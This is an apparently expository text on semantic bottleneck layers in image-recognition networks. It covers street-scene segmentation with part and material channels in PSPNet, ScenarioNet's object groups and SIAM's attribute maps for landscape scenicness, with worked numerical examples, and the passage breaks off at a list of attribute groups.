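# Semantic bottleneck layers for segmentation and scene recognition

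## What a semantic bottleneck is

A semantic bottleneck is a narrow layer in an image-recognition network that all the information used for the output must pass through. Each channel in the layer stands for a concept with an ordinary name, such as "wheel", "skin" or "metal". In most trained networks, nobody has chosen what the inner layers respond to, and the thousands of numbers in them have no agreed meaning. A network with a semantic bottleneck instead computes its output from a short list of values that a person can, at least in principle, read, check and alter.

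Several groups built such networks in 2018 and 2019. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced each picture with a caption and a short set of questions and answers, then classified or retrieved the picture from that text alone. Daniels and Metaxas (2018) built ScenarioNet, which recognises scene types from groups of objects that often occur together. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) inserted a layer of object parts and materials into a network that labels street scenes, and they extended this work in 2021. In *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) rated the beauty of British landscapes from maps of 33 attributes, including "rugged" and "still water".

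The plan can fail in several ways. A short list of concepts may leave out information the model needs to produce accurate output. A channel labelled "skin" may also respond to other things of the same colour. Setting every car-part channel to zero may not remove the cars from the output. Checking for these failures requires measurements, and some terms must be defined to describe them.

### Channels and 1×1 convolutions

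A digital photograph can be thought of as a stack of three maps, which hold the red, green and blue values for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window, often three positions by three, across the stack. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new map. Each set of weights produces one map, so a layer with 512 sets produces 512 maps, which are called the layer's channels.

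A convolutional network is mostly a long series of such layers, with simple non-linear steps in between. Later layers usually work on coarser grids, so each position summarises a sizeable patch of the photograph. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the error at the output, but it doesn't require any individual channel to represent a concept we can name, such as wheels.

A bottleneck layer can be as simple as a 1×1 convolution, whose window covers a single position. Each new channel is a weighted sum of the existing channels at that position, without input from neighbouring positions. For example, if three channels have the values 2, 0 and 1 at some position, and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 3, the new channel has the value 4 there. The same weights apply everywhere in the image. With 70 sets of weights, a 1×1 convolution turns 512 channels into 70. If one of those sets gives a high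 sum on wheels and a low sum elsewhere, its channel acts as a wheel detector across the whole image.

### Two tasks and their scores

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a label, such as road, person or car. Scene classification, also called scene recognition, gives the whole image one label, such as kitchen or coast. The landscape task outputs a single number instead of a label.

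The obvious score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly. A network can score well on it while ignoring anything small. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. For one class, it is the number of pixels that have the label in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number that have it in either. The mean over all classes is mIoU.

If a picture has 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels, a network that labels all 100 as road has a pixel accuracy of 90%, even though it misses the person entirely. The IoU for road is 90%, because the overlap is 90 pixels and the union is 100. The IoU for person is 0, because the overlap is 0 and the union is 10. The mIoU is the mean of the two, 45%.

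The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose another network finds all 10 person pixels but also labels 12 road pixels as person. Pixel accuracy falls to 88%. Road now has an IoU of 78/90, about 87%, and person has 10/22, about 45%, so the mIoU is roughly 66%. This network has slightly lower pixel accuracy than the first but a much higher mIoU. Losch and colleagues saw the scores diverge in practice and traced this to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which favours pixel accuracy and does not take mIoU into account.

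The usual score for scene classification, top-1 accuracy, has the same weakness. It is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, so rare classes hardly affect it. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports mean class accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

### The definition

A network with a semantic bottleneck computes its output in two steps. A function g maps the image x to concept values, c = g(x), and a function f maps those values to the output, ŷ = f(c), so ŷ = f(g(x)). The notation follows Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who stress in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". In segmentation networks, c is a stack of maps, so f can receive evidence for a wheel at one location and for skin at another. When researchers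 insert the bottleneck into an ordinary trained network, called the host network, g consists of the upstream layers and the new concept layer, and f consists of the downstream layers.

Almost any network can be cut in two and written as f(g(x)). A semantic bottleneck is interesting because the channels at the cut are few and named in advance, and the image can affect the output only through them.

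The concepts are named in advance, meaning that people choose them and then train each channel to detect one. Losch and colleagues insist on this because earlier networks learned their concepts along with the rest of their weights, and nothing guaranteed that those concepts would make sense to a person. Training the channels this way requires labelled data, such as many pictures in which someone has marked the wheels. The pictures don't have to come from the final task. Marcos and colleagues took their attribute labels from one photo collection and their scenicness ratings from another. A channel may still not detect the concept it was trained on reliably, so its alignment, which is how closely its activity follows the presence of that concept, has to be measured.

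Two of the four main works fit this condition loosely. In ScenarioNet, the objects have names from the start, but matrix factorisation is used to learn from the data which objects to group. The bottleneck of Bucher and colleagues has no fixed list of channels because its content is sentences. They define it as a point in the pipeline where the representation is "entirely expressed with natural language", which preserves the condition's intent without requiring a fixed list.

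No particular number of concepts defines a semantic bottleneck. Losch and colleagues wanted the smallest set of concepts that still allowed good performance, and they describe going from thousands of channels to tens. They tried sets of 6 to 377 concepts, and the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues has 112. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) write in *CBM-Bench* that more concepts can cover more of what the task needs but make the model harder to interpret. Even a few channels can carry more information than their names describe, because each channel holds a graded number at every position rather than a yes or no. When this extra information reaches the output, the bottleneck has leakage.

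In a semantic bottleneck, the output depends on the image only through the named concepts. Many other networks predict concepts as an extra training task but compute the main output directly from the image features. Koh and colleagues point out that changing a predicted concept in such a network does not change the output. If the output depends on both the concepts and the image, changing a concept does have an effect, but the image still supplies the original evidence through its own path. To intervene on a concept is to change its channel's value by hand and rerun the downstream layers. This shows how the output depends on that concept only if there is no other path from the image to the output.

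Alshami and colleagues express this as conditional independence, meaning that y is independent of x given c. The network's architecture guarantees this for its own output, but for the true label it rests on the assumption that the chosen concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the answer. With a few dozen concepts, that assumption will often be false, and leakage can then improve the network's fit to the training labels.

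### Four near misses

The most similar method is nearly a decade older. In *Object Bank* (2010), Li, Su and colleagues described each picture by the responses of 200 ready-made detectors for objects named in advance, such as sailboats, bears and water. A simple linear classifier then recognised the scene from those responses alone. But each detector ran at 12 scales, which produced 2,400 response maps per picture. Li and colleagues summarised each map by its highest value in each of 21 cells (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths), which gave 50,400 numbers per picture. They name this high dimensionality as the main technical difficulty, and they addressed it with a penalty that can discard whole objects.

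Object Bank's detectors also were not part of a larger network. Losch and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to their work, but note that their detectors start from the features of a strong pretrained network and are then inserted back into it as a layer. If Object Bank used a single scale and were part of a network, it would be hard to exclude from the definition of a semantic bottleneck.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) works in the opposite order. It takes a network already trained for some ordinary purpose, compares each channel's map with labelled pictures of about 1,200 concepts, and names the channel after its best match if the match is good enough. This doesn't change the network. Many channels never get a name, and later layers use them as freely as the named ones. The method shows what a layer happens to contain, but doesn't guarantee that the contents will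 be readable.

In one of their experiments, they mixed the 256 channels of a layer by a random rotation. The next layer can undo this exactly, so the network's ability to tell images apart is unaffected, but the number of distinct concepts that single channels matched fell by 80%. Two layers can therefore be equally good for the task even if one is much harder to interpret, which is a fair argument for assigning concepts to channels during training. Current usage is looser, and the models that Alshami and colleagues classify as unsupervised concept bottleneck models include some that discover patterns first and label them afterwards. Those are not semantic bottlenecks by the definition here.

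Interpretable basis decomposition has its vocabulary ready beforehand and fails for another reason. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from a trained classifier, which scores class k by multiplying the image's features a by a weight vector wₖ. For each of 660 concepts they train a linear detector on the same features, which gives the concept a direction q. Then they rewrite the class weights as a sum of a few concept directions and a remainder:

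wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The coefficients s are positive, and the method picks concepts one at a time to make the residual r as small as it can. Multiplying both sides by a splits the class score into one share for each concept and one for r, which doesn't correspond to any named concept. In a living room example, "wall" accounts for 24.8% of the score, "sofa" for 9.3%, and the residual for 40.2%. In a topiary garden, "hedge" accounts for 21%, "sheep" for 4.5%, and the residual for 46%.

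The method has the merit of reporting the unexplained part. Still, the explanation comes after the fact, and the classifier continues to use all of wₖ, including the residual. Marcos and colleagues consider their own network closely related to this method. The main difference, they say, is that theirs is trained end to end and "does not allow a residual".

The scene classifier of López-Cifuentes and colleagues has two parallel branches. One works from the output of a segmentation network, which labels the picture with 150 classes of object and surface, and the other works from the photograph itself. The system multiplies the features of the two branches together, so the segmentation strengthens some image features and suppresses others. The labels are not a strict bottleneck, because information from the photograph can reach the classifier's output without passing through them.

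Without that path, only a semantic bottleneck with 150 channels remains. On ADE20K, which has 1,055 scene classes of very uneven size, this segmentation branch alone reached a top-1 accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 56.9% for the image branch alone and 62.6% for the two together. The segmentation branch did relatively worse on mean class accuracy, with 12.2% against 20.8% for the image branch and 27.0% for both. The open path improves accuracy, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the 150 named maps how much a given answer depends on them.

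### The later generalisation

Koh and colleagues, who cite Bucher's and Losch's groups among their predecessors, turned these special-purpose designs into a general method for building what they called concept bottleneck models. The method requires training data with concept labels. It resizes a layer of any end-to-end network to one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that ties each unit to its own concept.

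## Part and material channels in a street-scene segmentation network

Street scenes are a good place to try a semantic bottleneck because errors there can hurt people. *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (Losch, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The system may have missed the person, the person's appearance may have been confusing, or something else in the image may have caused the output. In an ordinary segmentation network, the reason is hard to trace among millions of weights.

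Training such a network from scratch with an extra loss on the bottleneck can give it named channels, but balancing that loss against the main one takes particular care. Losch and colleagues instead started from a network that already worked well and inserted the bottleneck between two of its layers.

### Cityscapes and PSPNet

The street scenes come from Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken through the windscreen of a moving car. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded them over several months in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, avoiding heavy rain and snow (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in detail, taking more than an hour and a half per image, and marked another 20,000 coarsely, in under seven minutes each. The detailed set has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images. The annotators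 used 30 classes, but the benchmark counts only 19, because the others are too rare.

The host network was PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, designed to make better use of context. They had noticed that an earlier network labelled a boat on a river as a car from its appearance alone. Most of PSPNet is ResNet-101, a standard deep network made of residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. ResNet-101 produces feature maps with an eighth of the photograph's height and width. A pyramid pooling module then averages these maps over the whole image and over grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 cells, enlarges the averages to the maps' size and stacks them on the original maps. Every position then holds local features and summaries of its surroundings, and two more layers turn these into class scores.

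Losch and colleagues chose PSPNet partly for its accuracy and partly because its stages run in sequence. The shortcuts in a residual network stay inside blocks within each stage, so all information passing from the image to the output must go through any layer placed between two stages.

### Construction

Losch and colleagues started with a PSPNet trained on Cityscapes and froze it. They ran images from another dataset, Broden+, through its upstream layers and trained a linear detector for each concept on the outputs at the chosen cut, using 5,000 steps with 16 images per step. They then inserted the detectors into the network as a layer and replaced the first downstream layer with one that accepts 70 channels. Finally, they retrained all the downstream layers on Cityscapes for 10,000 steps, keeping the upstream layers and the detectors frozen.

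They made two small changes to the original PSPNet training procedure, neither of which concerns the bottleneck. Because their hardware was limited, they trained on crops of 651 pixels a side instead of 713. They also left out an auxiliary classifier that Zhao and colleagues attach partway through the network during training to make optimisation easier.

Freezing the detectors and the layers upstream of them keeps each channel responding to the concept it is named after. Cityscapes has labels for cars but not for car doors, so the last training step has no concept labels. If the Cityscapes loss could alter the detectors, it would push them towards whatever best separates the 19 classes, and nothing in the data would keep the wheel channel responding to wheels. Altering the upstream layers would have a similar effect, because the detectors would then receive different inputs. In the short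 workshop paper *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele give the missing concept labels as their reason for keeping the host network fixed while the detectors train.

The construction determines what each channel computes, but the downstream layers can combine the 70 maps in any way that lowers the segmentation error, even if a person would not think of that combination.

### The vocabulary

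*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Broden+, a cleaned-up version of Broden, the labelled image dataset that Bau and colleagues had assembled for Network Dissection. Broden+ contains 57,095 images from several older datasets. Xiao and colleagues merged labels with similar meanings, such as stone and concrete, and dropped rare ones, including parts that appeared in fewer than 20 images and materials that appeared in fewer than 50.

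Losch and colleagues count 351 parts and 26 materials in this collection, for a total of 377 concepts. Xiao and colleagues also list 26 materials, but only 152 part classes. Neither group explains the difference, but the larger figure may count the same part separately for each object, so that a car door and a van door are two concepts.

From the 377, Losch and colleagues picked 70 by hand as relevant to street scenes. Furniture and domestic appliances went first, then anything to do with animals. The 59 parts that remained belong to 12 kinds of object:

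| Object | Part channels |
|---|---|
| Person | arm, back, ear, eye, eyebrow, foot, hair, hand, head, leg, mouth, neck, nose, torso |
| Car | bumper, door, headlight, mirror, roof, taillight, wheel, window, windshield |
| Bus | door, headlight, mirror, roof, wheel, window |
| Van | door, headlight, taillight, wheel, window, windshield |
| Building | door, roof, shop, wall, window |
| Train | coach, coach roof, head, head roof, headlight |
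| Bike | chain, handle, saddle, wheel |
| Lamp | arm, bulb, shade |
| Motorbike | handle, headlight, wheel |
| Truck | wheel, windshield |
| Road | crosswalk |
| Sky | cloud |

The 11 materials are brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile and wood. (The printed list in the 2019 paper omits the neck, the bus roof and the train coach, but all three appear in its plots.)

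Broden+ also labels textures and whole objects. The texture labels apply to entire images and don't mark where the texture is. The object labels mark individual pixels, but Losch and colleagues left out every object at the same level as the Cityscapes classes. A "car" channel would have made the output easy to predict, but an engineer would have learned almost nothing from it, since the only explanation for the label "car" would have been that the car channel was active. In their words, it would "just shift the segmentation task to an earlier layer". They wanted concepts subordinate to the classes, so that the network could label a car based on evidence of wheels, doors and metal.

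The exclusion is imperfect. The list has six wheel channels, one for each kind of vehicle listed with wheels, and a detector that separates car wheels from van wheels already partly separates cars from vans. The foliage channel is nearly equivalent to the Cityscapes vegetation class. By contrast, the list contains no parts of traffic signs, so the downstream layers must recognise a sign from its material or from indirect evidence.

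### One pixel on a car door

Suppose the bottleneck sits after the fourth stage of PSPNet, where the maps have an eighth of the image's resolution. A pixel at row 400 and column 640, on the door of a parked car, then corresponds to row 50 and column 80 in the maps. The frozen upstream layers produce 1,024 numbers at that position. These reflect both the door panel and the area around it, because the earlier convolutions mix in information from nearby pixels.

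Each detector takes its own weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers and adds a constant. If the detectors work, the car-door and metal channels should have high values, the van-door channel a lower one, and the eyebrow channel a very low one. These 70 values replace the original 1,024, and the rest of the network has no other information about that position.

The next stage combines the channel values at one position with those at nearby positions, where the car-wheel and car-window channels may be high. The pyramid module adds averages over larger regions, and the last two layers turn the result into 19 class scores. The network then enlarges the score maps to the size of the photograph. If "car" has the highest score at row 400 and column 640, the network labels that pixel "car".

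### Six places to cut

Losch and colleagues tried this at six places in the network. A public reimplementation of PSPNet, *pspnet.py*, shows where the different numbers of input channels come from.

| Placement | Upstream layers end with | Map size relative to the image | Input channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | the three opening convolutions | 1/2, or 1/4 after pooling | 128 |
| Block 2 | the first group of residual blocks | 1/4 | 256 |
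| Block 3 | the second group | 1/8 | 512 |
| Block 4 | the third group | 1/8 | 1,024 |
| Pyramid | the pyramid pooling module | 1/8 | 4,096 |
| Penultimate | the layer before the final classifier | 1/8 | 512 |

Reducing to 70 channels removes fewer than half of the channels at block 1, but cuts their number by a factor of more than fifty after the pyramid.

The placement also changes the information available to the detectors. In the reimplementation, each position after the three opening convolutions depends on a patch of the photograph only 11 pixels wide, or 15 counting the pooling step that follows. A weighted sum of features from such a patch probably could not distinguish a bus mirror from a car mirror. A channel at that depth is more likely to respond to colours and edges that often occur with its concept. Detectors placed later in the network receive better features, drawn from far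 more context.

The bottleneck's position also determines how much of the network comes after it. When the bottleneck follows block 4, the concepts still pass through the final group of residual blocks and the pyramid module, which remain as opaque as before. When it follows the pyramid module, only two layers remain, and the class scores at each spatial position depend on a 3×3 neighbourhood of the bottleneck, or 630 numbers. At the penultimate position, only a 1×1 convolution remains, so each class score is a weighted sum of 70 concept values, and all the weights fit in a table of 19 rows and 70 columns. This version is the easiest to read, but it also lost the most accuracy.

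### The journal version's equations

In the notation f(g(x)), the bottleneck is the last layer of g. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, write this layer out in full. They call it the supervised bottleneck, to distinguish it from a variant that needs no concept labels. If xᵢ is the list of numbers at one position after stage i, the bottleneck consists of two 1×1 convolutions side by side:

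f_parts(xᵢ) = W_parts · xᵢ + b_parts

f_materials(xᵢ) = W_materials · xᵢ + b_materials

W_parts is a table of weights with one row for each of the 59 parts, and W_materials has one for each of the 11 materials. The b terms are the added constants. Joining the two outputs gives the 70 channels. When the bottleneck is placed after stage 4, xᵢ has 1,024 entries, so the bottleneck has 70 × 1,024 weights and 70 constants, or 71,750 adjustable numbers.

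Parts and materials need separate losses because one pixel can have both kinds of label. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel on a cat's leg, which Broden labels as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. A pixel on a car door can likewise be both "door" and "metal". The loss for each group is

L = CE(σ(f(xᵢ)), label)

The softmax function σ raises e to the power of each channel value and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the correct concept's share. Suppose the car-door channel has the value 4, van door 2 and car window 0, and all other parts have values too low to matter. The shares are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the label is "car door", the loss is 0.14. If it is "van door", the loss is 2.14, and training changes the weights to raise the van-door channel relative to the others.

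Now suppose metal has the value 3 and glass 1. A single softmax over both parts and materials would give car door 64% and metal 23%, and raising the value of either would lower the other's percentage, although both labels are correct. With a separate softmax for each group, metal's percentage depends only on the material values and is 88%.

The softmax depends only on the differences between the channels in a group, so adding 10 to every part channel at a position would leave the loss unchanged. The concept labels therefore determine those differences but not the channels' common level. Losch and colleagues use the softmax only to compute the loss, so the downstream layers receive the raw values, including the common level. Applying the softmax to the channels themselves made the segmentation much worse.

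Training first adjusts only the W and b terms, in five passes over Broden+, and then only the downstream layers, in 60 passes over the Cityscapes training images. The next stage of the network was built for 1,024 input channels but now receives 70. An additional layer could expand the 70 back to 1,024, but it might also increase what the network can represent, which would make the comparison with the original less clear. Losch and colleagues avoided this by replacing the first convolution of the next stage with one that takes 70 inputs.

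For PSPNet, the journal version keeps only the bottleneck placements after stages 3 and 4 and after the pyramid. It also adds a second network, the newer MS-OCRNet, with bottlenecks after stages 3, 4 and 5.

### Concept labels from other pictures

The detectors learn from Broden+ images but are applied to Cityscapes. Broden+ includes indoor scenes and close-ups of surfaces, and Losch and colleagues describe its images as mostly outside the domain of Cityscapes. This mismatch also limited the concept vocabulary. In 2021 they considered adding a few whole objects, including mirrors, but the labelled mirrors were in indoor scenes.

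Borrowing the labels saved a great deal of work. Annotating the 2,975 Cityscapes training images with ordinary classes took an hour and a half per image, or well over 4,000 hours in total, and marking every eyebrow, saddle and taillight would have taken longer. However, Xiao and colleagues note that where a picture shows several materials, the annotators who made the borrowed labels may have marked only one.

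The greater difficulty is that the upstream layers have adapted to street scenes, while the detectors are trained on those layers' output for photographs of other things. A detector might learn to find skin by its colour in portraits and then respond to an orange construction beacon in the street. Training can't detect this error because no label in the second phase marks where skin is. Low error on Broden+ is therefore weak evidence that a channel detects the concept it is named after on Cityscapes. Losch and colleagues later labelled parts in 100 Cityscapes images by hand to measure alignment there directly.

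## Object-group and attribute channels in scene networks

A network that labels every pixel needs detailed concept maps, and Losch and colleagues kept several layers after the bottleneck in most of their versions to combine evidence from neighbouring positions. When a network gives one answer for a whole photograph, it can compute that answer from the concepts with little more than a weighted sum. ScenarioNet does this to identify a scene, and SIAM (semantically interpretable activation maps), a 2019 network by Marcos, Lobry and Tuia, does it to rate a landscape.

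### ScenarioNet's groups of objects

*ScenarioNet* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2018), a paper for a workshop on explainable AI, describes a network in which each channel stands for a "scenario", a group of objects that occur together. One scenario might consist of a bed and a lamp, another of a sofa and a television. Each channel ends in a single score for its scenario over the whole image.

The scenarios come from a table A, built from training images whose objects people have listed. A has one row per object and one column per image, with a 1 where the object is present and a 0 where it is absent. Matrix factorisation approximates this large table by the product of two smaller ones. W has a row for each object and a column for each scenario, and its entries measure how strongly the object belongs to the scenario. H has a row for each scenario and a column for each image, and its entries measure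 how strongly the scenario is present. All entries of W and H lie between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the factorisation looks for the W and H that minimise

‖Ω ∘ (A − min(WH, 1))‖² + α₁‖WᵀW − diag(WᵀW)‖² + α₂‖W‖₁ + α₃‖H‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the real table and the approximation. The approximation is capped at 1 because 1 already means an object is present, even if two scenarios in the same image both contain it. The weights Ω make errors on rare objects count for more, because otherwise the most common objects would dominate the result. The α₁ term penalises overlap between scenarios. WᵀW compares every pair of columns in W, and subtracting its diagonal leaves only the comparisons between different scenarios. The last two terms add up the entries of W and H, which pushes many of them to zero, so each scenario has few objects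 and each image few scenarios.

A small example shows the terms pulling against each other. Take four objects and four images:

| Object | Bedroom | Living room | Studio flat | Television room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Television | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two scenarios nearly reproduce this table. One contains the bed and the lamp, and the other contains the sofa, the television and, with some weight w, the lamp. The bedroom has only the bed scenario, the studio flat has both, and the other two rooms have only the sofa scenario. This makes every entry for bed, sofa and television correct. The studio flat's lamp gets 1 + w, which the cap reduces to the correct value of 1.

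The error comes from the living room and the television room, which both get the value w for the lamp although only the living room has one. With Ω set to 1 everywhere, the error is (1 − w)² + w², which equals 1 if w is 0 or 1 and has its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0.5. The overlap penalty adds 2α₁w², because the scenarios share only the lamp and WᵀW counts each pair twice. If α₁ is 0.25 and the sparsity terms are small enough to ignore, the best w drops to 0.4. The second scenario is then "sofa, television and sometimes a lamp", and its score can't be used to tell the living room from the television room.

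The factorisation needs object lists, which a new photograph doesn't have, so Daniels and Metaxas trained VGG-16, a standard 16-layer convolutional network, to predict the scenario scores from the pixels. They replaced its fully connected layers, which hold most of its weights, with an average over each of the final feature maps. This is a large part of why ScenarioNet has far fewer parameters than comparable networks. It predicts 25 to 70 scenario scores, depending on the experiment.

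Multinomial logistic regression then predicts the scene from these scores alone. For each scene class, it computes a weighted sum of the scenario scores plus a constant, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose the studio flat scores 0.9 on the bed scenario and 0.8 on the sofa scenario, and the constants are zero. If "bedroom" has weights of 3 and −2, and "living room" has −2 and 3, their totals are 1.1 and 0.6. The softmax gives "bedroom" a probability of 62%, and a reader can see that the bed scenario added 2.7 to its total and the sofa scenario subtracted 1.6.

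ScenarioNet's classifier takes only the scenario scores as input, so its decisions depend on its scenarios. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) doubted this in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*. They described ScenarioNet as predicting scenarios jointly with the scene class, which need not make the class depend on the scenarios. That objection would be fair if the scenarios and the class were parallel outputs.

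Multiplying W by the predicted scenario scores also gives an estimate for each object. These estimates are only as specific as the scenarios. In the example, a full score on the sofa scenario always gives the lamp a value of 0.4, whether or not there is a lamp. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (2022), a later paper in the same line of work, considers an agent that can adjust its sensors to capture more detail about a scene before labelling it.

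### SIAM's attribute maps

SIAM rates how beautiful a landscape is rather than classifying the scene, and two photographs of the same kind of place can have very different ratings. The ratings come from ScenicOrNot, where people score photographs taken across Great Britain from 1 to 10. Workman, Souvenir and Jacobs used the same ratings in *Understanding and Mapping Natural Beauty* (2016), where they define this "scenicness" as the natural beauty of outdoor scenes. They show images averaging above 7 as typical scenic ones and images averaging below 3 as typical unscenic ones.

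A rating like this is hard to check because people disagree about beauty, so Marcos and colleagues place more objective properties between the image and the score. They use 33 relevant attributes from the SUN Attributes database, which labels photographs with properties such as materials, activities and natural features. They build on ResNet-50, a smaller version of the network inside PSPNet. It produces a 15×15 map for each attribute from a 500×500 pixel image, and SIAM uses only the central 11×11 positions to reduce distortions at the border.

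The attribute labels apply to whole images, so training first averages each map into a single number. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), turns that number v into a probability aᵢ between 0 and 1. The loss compares it with the label āᵢ, which is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent:

L_SUN = −(1/33) Σᵢ [āᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − āᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ)]

(The published equation omits the minus sign, so training with it as written would reward wrong answers.) The labels don't mark where in the image an attribute is. The maps can still indicate rough locations, because a high average requires high values somewhere, but nothing forces those values to be in the right place.

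The rating uses the maps before averaging. For each attribute, SIAM learns a template Tᵢ, an 11×11 grid of weights that it multiplies position by position with the attribute's map Aᵢ. The sum over all positions is zᵢ, and the rating is

y = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₃z₃₃ + b

The constant b can represent the average rating. Scenicness has its own loss, the squared difference between the predicted rating and the average human one:

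L_SoN = (y − ȳ)²

The templates let an attribute affect the rating differently depending on where it appears in the image. Farming raises the rating in the bottom half and lowers it in the top third. Most of the strong attributes affect the rating in the same direction wherever they appear. Hiking, rugged, ocean, still water and ice (which includes snow) raise it, and metal, glass, wire, transport and dry lower it.

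Marcos and colleagues computed zᵢ without an added constant so that an attribute would affect the rating only if the network had detected it. Their equations don't guarantee this. A map average of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so an attribute with a lower probability has a negative average. A negative map multiplied by a negative template raises the rating, so a landscape can be rated higher for not containing metal.

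### Two datasets with no images in common

SIAM learned attributes from 11,414 SUN images and scenicness from 150,000 ScenicOrNot images, and no image in either set has both kinds of label. Marcos and colleagues first trained the ResNet on attributes alone. They then trained the whole model with the combined loss

L = L_SUN + 0.1 L_SoN

and fed it samples from the two datasets alternately. A SUN image produces only an attribute error, which changes the ResNet. A ScenicOrNot image produces only a rating error, which changes the templates, the final weights and also the ResNet. If the rating is wrong by 2 points, the squared error is 4, and the factor of 0.1 reduces it to 0.4. Marcos and colleagues chose the small factor to prevent the model from improving its ratings at the expense of its attributes.

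Losch and colleagues solved the same problem by freezing their detectors. SIAM's detectors keep changing, and continued training on attribute labels keeps them matched to their names. The predicted ratings were much worse when Marcos and colleagues froze the ResNet. But only the SUN images have attribute labels, so training doesn't penalise a shift in what the "rugged" channel responds to on British landscapes. Marcos and colleagues later labelled 90 ScenicOrNot images to check the attributes there directly.

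### Readability after the bottleneck

SIAM's downstream part has 33 templates of 121 weights each, which fit on one page as 33 small pictures. The rating is the sum of the attributes' contributions and b, and each contribution is itself a sum over positions. ScenarioNet is simpler, with one weight for each pair of scenario and scene class. In both networks, a reader who has the channel values can calculate by hand how much changing one value would change the output.

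The segmentation network with a bottleneck after block 4 doesn't allow such a calculation, because many layers follow the concepts. The effect of a wheel channel depends on the other 69 channels and their values nearby, so the only practical way to find it is to change the channel and rerun the network. Marcos and colleagues criticised the design for this reason in 2020. However, the number of layers after the concepts depends partly on where the bottleneck is placed, and with the bottleneck at the penultimate position, the segmentation network is as linear as SIAM.

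Linear weights can also be misread. The attributes hiking, rugged and mountain tend to occur together, and a linear model can often divide a shared effect among such attributes in several ways with almost the same error. A small weight for one of them therefore doesn't prove that people are indifferent to it. A simple last step also doesn't explain the layers before the bottleneck, which remain as complicated as in any other network.

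The main limitation is that a weighted sum gives each concept the same effect whatever else is in the image. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, use the arctic fox as an example, which has white fur or brown fur depending on conditions, but not both. Let s(white, brown) be a linear score for "arctic fox", with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Any such score satisfies

s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

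because both sides contain each weight once and the constant twice. The two correct combinations therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two incorrect ones both score below it. The segmentation network's later layers can learn a rule like this, but they leave the reader with little idea of which rule they learned.

### Groups of attributes that interact

The contextual semantic interpretable bottleneck, which Marcos and colleagues introduced in 2020, compromises between the two by letting attributes interact only in small groups that a person can list. It again predicts scenicness, this time with all 102 SUN attributes. A ResNet-50 predicts a probability for each attribute, a grouping layer combines these into 150 possible groups, and the rating is a weighted sum of a few group values. Unlike SIAM, this model has no spatial templates, so an attribute's position does not affect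 the rating.

The value of group i is a weighted geometric mean of the attribute probabilities aⱼ:

zᵢ = a₁^Gᵢ₁ · a₂^Gᵢ₂ · … · a₁₀₂^Gᵢ₁₀₂

The weights Gᵢⱼ are never negative and add to 1 within a group. An attribute with weight 0 has no effect, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. The formula is a soft version of logical AND. If a group gives climbing and snow a weight of 0.5 each, and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, its value is √0.72, or about 0.85. If the probability of snow falls to 0.01, the value falls to 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would still be 0.46. The AND is much softer for attributes with low weights. An attribute with a weight of 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 reduces the group's value by only 37%.

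Groups with random weights would be a poor starting point, since most would require combinations that never occur. Their values would stay near zero and provide almost no signal for training. Marcos and colleagues therefore pretrained the groups without any ratings, using a loss with three parts:

- L_on rewards each group for being strongly active in at least one image of a batch, and each image for having at least one strongly active group.
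- L_off penalises groups that are active in every image.
- L_H rewards differences between the activity patterns of any two groups and of any two images.

The final layer multiplies each group's value by a weight, keeps the K largest contributions and adds them to 4.43, the average rating in the training set. During training, Marcos and colleagues computed the rating for every K from 1 to 8 and for K = 150, and averaged the losses. After training, a user can choose K to set how many groups an explanation may contain.

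Training had three stages. The ResNet first learned attributes for 20,000 steps, and the groups were then learned over 4,000 steps with the ResNet frozen. Finally, the whole model trained for 50,000 steps jointly on SUN and ScenicOrNot images, with the rating loss again multiplied by 0.1. This last stage mattered a lot, as it had for SIAM.

### Nine groups

Of the 150 groups, only nine ended up mattering, in the sense that they can move the rating by about half a point or more. Together they use 27 of the 102 attributes. The supplement to *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (2020) lists them with the number of points each adds when fully active:

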